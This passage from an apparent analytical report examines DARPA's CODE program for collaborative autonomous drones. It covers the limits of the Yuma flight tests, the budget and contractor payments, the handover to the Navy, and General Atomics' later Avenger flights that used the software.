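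Simulated air defenses are easier to justify, because testers cannot fire real missiles at a research aircraft in every run, and a simulation can remove an aircraft from the team without destroying it. Having Johns Hopkins supply the threats, rather than Raytheon, also helps, because a company that builds both the software and its opponent may unintentionally fit one to the other. But the result is only as good as the model of the enemy, and DARPA did not publish how the simulated defenses behaved or how often they "shot down" an aircraft.

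The Tigershark had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended to equip. Slower flight gives the software more time to compute. An aircraft flying at 500 miles per hour crosses a defended zone 50 miles wide in six minutes, while one flying at 50 miles per hour takes an hour. Testers can correct for this by shrinking the zone to five miles, so that the slower aircraft also crosses it in six minutes. DARPA reported a similar correction, in which the simulated threats were scaled to the Tigershark's capabilities.

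Scaling does not correct everything. If the testers also reduced the distances between the aircraft, they made communication easier, because a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance and so is a hundred times stronger at a tenth of the distance. A faster aircraft also has a wider turning circle and may have different sensors, so an algorithm that works on a Tigershark needs new tests even if the code transfers easily.

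The loss of communications and GPS raises a similar doubt, because DARPA did not explain how it created these conditions. Testers can transmit a jamming signal, or they can switch off a link and have the software ignore the satellite receiver. Switching things off is cheaper and safer, and it is a fair test of what a team does with no signal. But under real jamming, a link may work for a few seconds at a time, or for some aircraft and not others, and this is when the aircraft are most likely to end up with different information about the situation.

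### Four runs without a score

DARPA's releases on the Yuma tests contain no success rates. The agency did not publish how many targets the aircraft found, missed or misidentified, or how many aircraft were lost to the simulated defenses. It also did not define success, so a run in which five of six aircraft survive and hit half the targets could count as a success or a failure, depending on what the commander had asked for.

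Even a perfect score in the capstone would leave a lot of room for doubt. A system that succeeds only half the time would still complete four out of four independent runs about one time in 16. The three weeks of tests in 2018 probably produced more data, but DARPA did not report the number of runs.

DARPA also described no runs at Yuma in which the same aircraft flew the same missions with collaboration turned off. In such runs, aircraft that lost contact would have reverted to their last programmed missions, as earlier aircraft did. The difference in targets found or aircraft lost would have been a measure of CODE's value.

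In the Yuma flights, six real aircraft flew with CODE's software and worked with simulated teammates. DARPA reported that the aircraft adapted to new targets and threats after losing contact with their commander, which is considerably more than the Phase 1 simulations or Phase 2 infrastructure tests had shown. This account is not independent, since DARPA had paid for the program and was about to hand it over to the Navy.

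DARPA had planned a study that could have filled many of these gaps. The February 2018 budget book included an "independent, fully-informed modeling, simulation, and analysis effort" to validate the final versions of the software in fiscal year 2019. Such a study could simulate a mission hundreds of times, with and without collaboration, at the speed of the intended aircraft. It could also use the Yuma flights to check whether the model was realistic. DARPA reported on the capstone in March 2019 but included no results from the study.

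## What did CODE cost, and what did the government get for it?

In April 2014, DARPA planned to share $54.3 million among CODE's contractors: $14.3 million in Phase 1, $15 million in Phase 2 and $25 million in Phase 3, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. Five years later, the program's line in DARPA's budget had reached about $125.4 million. The two totals are not comparable, because the $54.3 million was only for companies working under the solicitation, while the $125.4 million covered everything DARPA charged to the line.

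### The budget, year by year

A DARPA budget book normally has three figures for each program: the amount for the previous year, an estimate for the current year and a request for the next. The best figure for any year is therefore in the latest book that covers it.

| Fiscal year | Millions of dollars | Budget book |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 8.000 | DARPA, February 2015 |
| 2015 | 19.000 | DARPA, February 2016 |
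| 2016 | 28.543 | DARPA, May 2017 |
| 2017 | 28.780 | DARPA, February 2018 |
| 2018 | 30.074 | DARPA, March 2019 |
| 2019 | 11.000 (estimate) | DARPA, March 2019 |
| Total | 125.397 | |

DARPA made the 2019 estimate halfway through that fiscal year, so the final amount, which would normally appear in the fiscal 2021 book, may differ. DARPA requested nothing for 2020, citing "program completion".

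CODE was a medium-sized program for its budget category. In 2018, its most expensive year, it took about a sixth of the category's $176.2 million, almost the same as DARPA's contribution to a hypersonic cruise missile. In 2019, as CODE wound down, DARPA planned to spend $147 million on a single hypersonic glide weapon.

CODE's budget figures could change a good deal between the request and the final account. In March 2014, DARPA requested $15 million for fiscal 2015. It raised its estimate to $25 million in February 2015, with the fiscal year under way, and a year later recorded $19 million.

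Ordinary reasons for such changes include cuts by Congress, transfers between DARPA programs, and the legal requirement that agencies set aside part of their research money for small businesses. DARPA's books show these adjustments only for the whole category, which had about ten programs in the March 2019 edition, so it is impossible to tell which of them changed CODE's 2015 figure. The 2019 figure also changed, from a request of $8 million to a later estimate of $11 million, while the 2018 figure barely changed.

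### Why the totals differ by $71 million

Part of the difference comes from work that DARPA bought outside the main development contracts. In fiscal 2015, it committed $784,058 of CODE money to Schafer Corporation through a Navy contracting office, according to DARPA's list of that year's obligations (legally binding commitments to pay). The list also shows Schafer working on many unrelated programs, including several in cybersecurity, which suggests that the company was helping DARPA's staff run programs rather than developing CODE's software.

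Beyond the software contracts, DARPA needed aircraft, test ranges and a simulated enemy for the flight tests, and it had also planned an independent modeling study. DARPA did not publish the prices of these items, and some may have been included in the integrators' contracts.

The program's delay of about two months can explain only a small part of the $71 million. Fiscal 2019 accounts for $11 million of that total, and it began in October 2018, before the program was planned to end.

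Most of the extra money came earlier. By the end of fiscal 2016, the budget line had reached $55.5 million, more than DARPA had planned to pay contractors in all three phases. The Phase 2 contracts had been announced only a few months before, and DARPA had planned to pay contractors $29.3 million for Phases 1 and 2 together. Some of the 2016 money may have paid for later work, because the Pentagon generally has two years to commit research funds. Even so, the budget was well above the contractor plan before Phase 3 began.

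The documents therefore explain why the budget line should be larger than the contractor plan, but not the size of the $71 million difference. Test costs may account for nearly all of it. Raytheon's Phase 3 work may also have cost far more than the planned $25 million. Without a breakdown of the budget line, nobody can tell whether CODE's contractors went over budget.

### What Lockheed Martin and Raytheon received

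Lockheed Martin's agreement is the best documented. ClearanceJobs' *Department of Defense Contracts Valued at $6.5 Million and Above* (2016), a copy of a Pentagon contract notice, has the government's funding and the company's own contribution, here in millions of dollars:

| | Government | Lockheed Martin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 4.347 | 2.173 | 6.520 |
| Phase 2 | 7.397 | 3.699 | 11.096 |
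| Both phases | 11.744 | 5.872 | 17.616 |

The notice also shows that $11.7 million was the government's funding for Lockheed Martin's agreement alone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Keeps CODEing* presented that figure as the total investment in the program up to that point, but DARPA's budget for CODE in fiscal 2014 and 2015 had already come to $27 million.

Lockheed Martin paid exactly a third of the cost. The agreement was an "other transaction", a type of contract exempt from many of the usual procurement rules. For prototypes, US law generally requires a large defense company to pay at least a third unless small businesses or companies new to defense work play a significant part. DARPA's budget line does not include the company's $5.9 million, so the total cost of CODE to everyone involved was more than $125.4 million.

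DARPA's budget line for CODE may also leave out a small amount of government money. In its list of 2015 obligations, DARPA entered $3.83 million for Lockheed Martin under CODE and another $120,000 under the label "CODE BA 6.2". The label suggests that the $120,000 was applied research money, which would fall outside the "6.3" line in the yearly table.

The contract values also may not match what was paid. When the Pentagon announced Lockheed Martin's $7.4 million contract for Phase 2, it had committed only $3.25 million. It expected to provide the rest for work due to finish in May 2017, but the notice does not prove that Lockheed Martin received it all.

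Much less is known about what Raytheon was paid, although it finished the software. DARPA did not specify the value of the company's Phase 2 contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. Lockheed Martin's share was almost exactly half of the planned $15 million, so Raytheon probably received about the same. DARPA kept only Raytheon for Phase 3, and the best available guide to its payment for that phase is the $25 million in the 2014 plan.

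*Lockheed Martin to tackle second phase of DARPA CODE project* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2016) reports that Leidos won a $4.2 million contract for Phase 1. Lockheed Martin received $4.3 million in government funding. If Raytheon received a similar amount, the three companies received nearly $13 million of the planned $14.3 million. This would leave about $1.5 million for the six smaller companies that DARPA (2016) listed as having technology contracts, or roughly $250,000 each. These estimates are based on a plan, but they suggest that DARPA spent most of its early contract money on complete systems and relatively little on specialist technology.

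### What the Navy took over

CODE produced government-owned software, not new aircraft. The Naval Air Systems Command took it over in 2019, along with a development kit, a repository and a test laboratory.

The software was the set of programs flown at Yuma. The development kit was for engineers writing new modules or adapting the software to another aircraft, and the repository stored the code and tracked its versions. Engineers could test a change in the laboratory before risking an aircraft on it. In its final budget entry, DARPA also planned to include a simulation environment in the package to make the technology easier to pass on.

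Government ownership matters because a company that controls a weapon's software can often charge the armed forces for every change or refuse to let a competitor make it. The government could give CODE to any contractor and could hire a company other than Raytheon to improve it. However, DARPA did not publish the terms, so it is unclear whether the government had full rights to every module, including the third-party algorithms.

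The handover also did not mean that the Navy had decided to use CODE. When DARPA announced it, the Navy still needed an aircraft to put the software on, money to adapt it and tests of its safety and usefulness. DARPA's March 2019 budget book still listed the Air Force, Army and Navy as "potential transition partners". The Navy's own use of CODE since then is hard to trace, and the Navy does not appear to have announced an aircraft in regular service that carries the software.

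### The Avenger flights

The clearest record of CODE's later use comes from General Atomics Aeronautical Systems (GA-ASI), which makes the Predator drone. GA-ASI (2020) reported that it flew an Avenger, a jet-powered unmanned aircraft, with government-supplied CODE software on 28 October 2020. The War Zone's *General Atomics Avenger Drone Flew An Autonomous Air-To-Air Mission* noted that the company owned the aircraft.

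The software controlled the Avenger's maneuvers for more than two hours without the usual input from a pilot. An operator set the objectives on a small commercial computer, and the software coordinated the Avenger and five simulated aircraft in a search for other aircraft.

DARPA had flown CODE on slow, propeller-driven Tigersharks and had designed it for "highly mobile ground and maritime targets". GA-ASI moved it to a jet and added functions for finding targets in the air. The company was not among the eight that DARPA had named for Phase 2, and it made the flight only 20 months after the final demonstration at Yuma. The flight is better evidence for the open architecture than anything DARPA reported during the program, because an outside company had changed both the software's mission and its aircraft.

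The move required GA-ASI to build adapters, on the ground and in the air, that carried the operator's instructions to the aircraft in the message format of Link 16, a military data link. The company did not report how long this took or what it cost, so the flight does not show whether reusing CODE was cheaper than starting again.

It also added little evidence on whether CODE could serve its original purpose. GA-ASI reported no jamming and no loss of satellite navigation. With only one real aircraft in the air, the test could not show how well several jets would share information over their radios.

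GA-ASI described the Avenger as a stand-in for Skyborg, an Air Force program to develop artificial intelligence for drones that accompany crewed fighters. That description does not show that the Air Force adopted CODE for Skyborg, because it came from the company, which had an interest in selling aircraft for that role.

### From team planner to connecting software

In a 2022 flight, GA-ASI combined CODE with a Lockheed Martin infrared sensor, which detects other aircraft by their heat, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. According to GA-ASI's *Live Fused Tracks for Lockheed Martin Embedded IRST Dynamically Updated Flight Path*, the agent and the sensor communicated through CODE and a government messaging standard. GA-ASI says it also used CODE and the messaging standard on other flights to connect its trained agents to a system that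 mixes real and simulated aircraft.

CODE's role seems to have changed. In 2020, it coordinated the search itself, with GA-ASI's additions. In the later accounts, it mainly connected other software to sensors and simulations, while trained agents made at least some of the decisions. If so, the open architecture may have remained useful longer than the algorithms DARPA spent years developing.

GA-ASI paid for a series of these flights from its internal research budget. A company spending its own money on CODE is better evidence that the software is useful than praise in a press release, although US contractors can recover some of their research costs through overhead charges on government contracts. GA-ASI also had a commercial reason to choose government software. It presented the flights as preparation for collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside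 its crewed fighters, and the Air Force may prefer a system that does not tie it to one supplier.

GA-ASI called CODE a government standard in its account of the 2022 flight. This probably overstates CODE's status. DARPA had described CODE as a program that used a standards-based architecture, and a company's use of the software does not make it a standard that other manufacturers must follow.

### Is CODE in today's combat aircraft programs?

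Evidence of CODE's influence is weaker after these flights. For an Avenger test in November 2023, GA-ASI (2024) credited its own "autonomy core" and software from three providers. The core may include lessons or software from CODE, but the name alone is not proof of either.

On 24 February 2026, GA-ASI and the Air Force flew an Avenger as a test aircraft for the collaborative combat program. According to GA-ASI (2026), they used the latest version of the government's Autonomy Start Kit. No known public document traces the kit to CODE, and the government could have written it from scratch or based it on another program. The arrangement does resemble the one from 2020, because in both cases the government supplied autonomy software and GA-ASI flew it on an Avenger.
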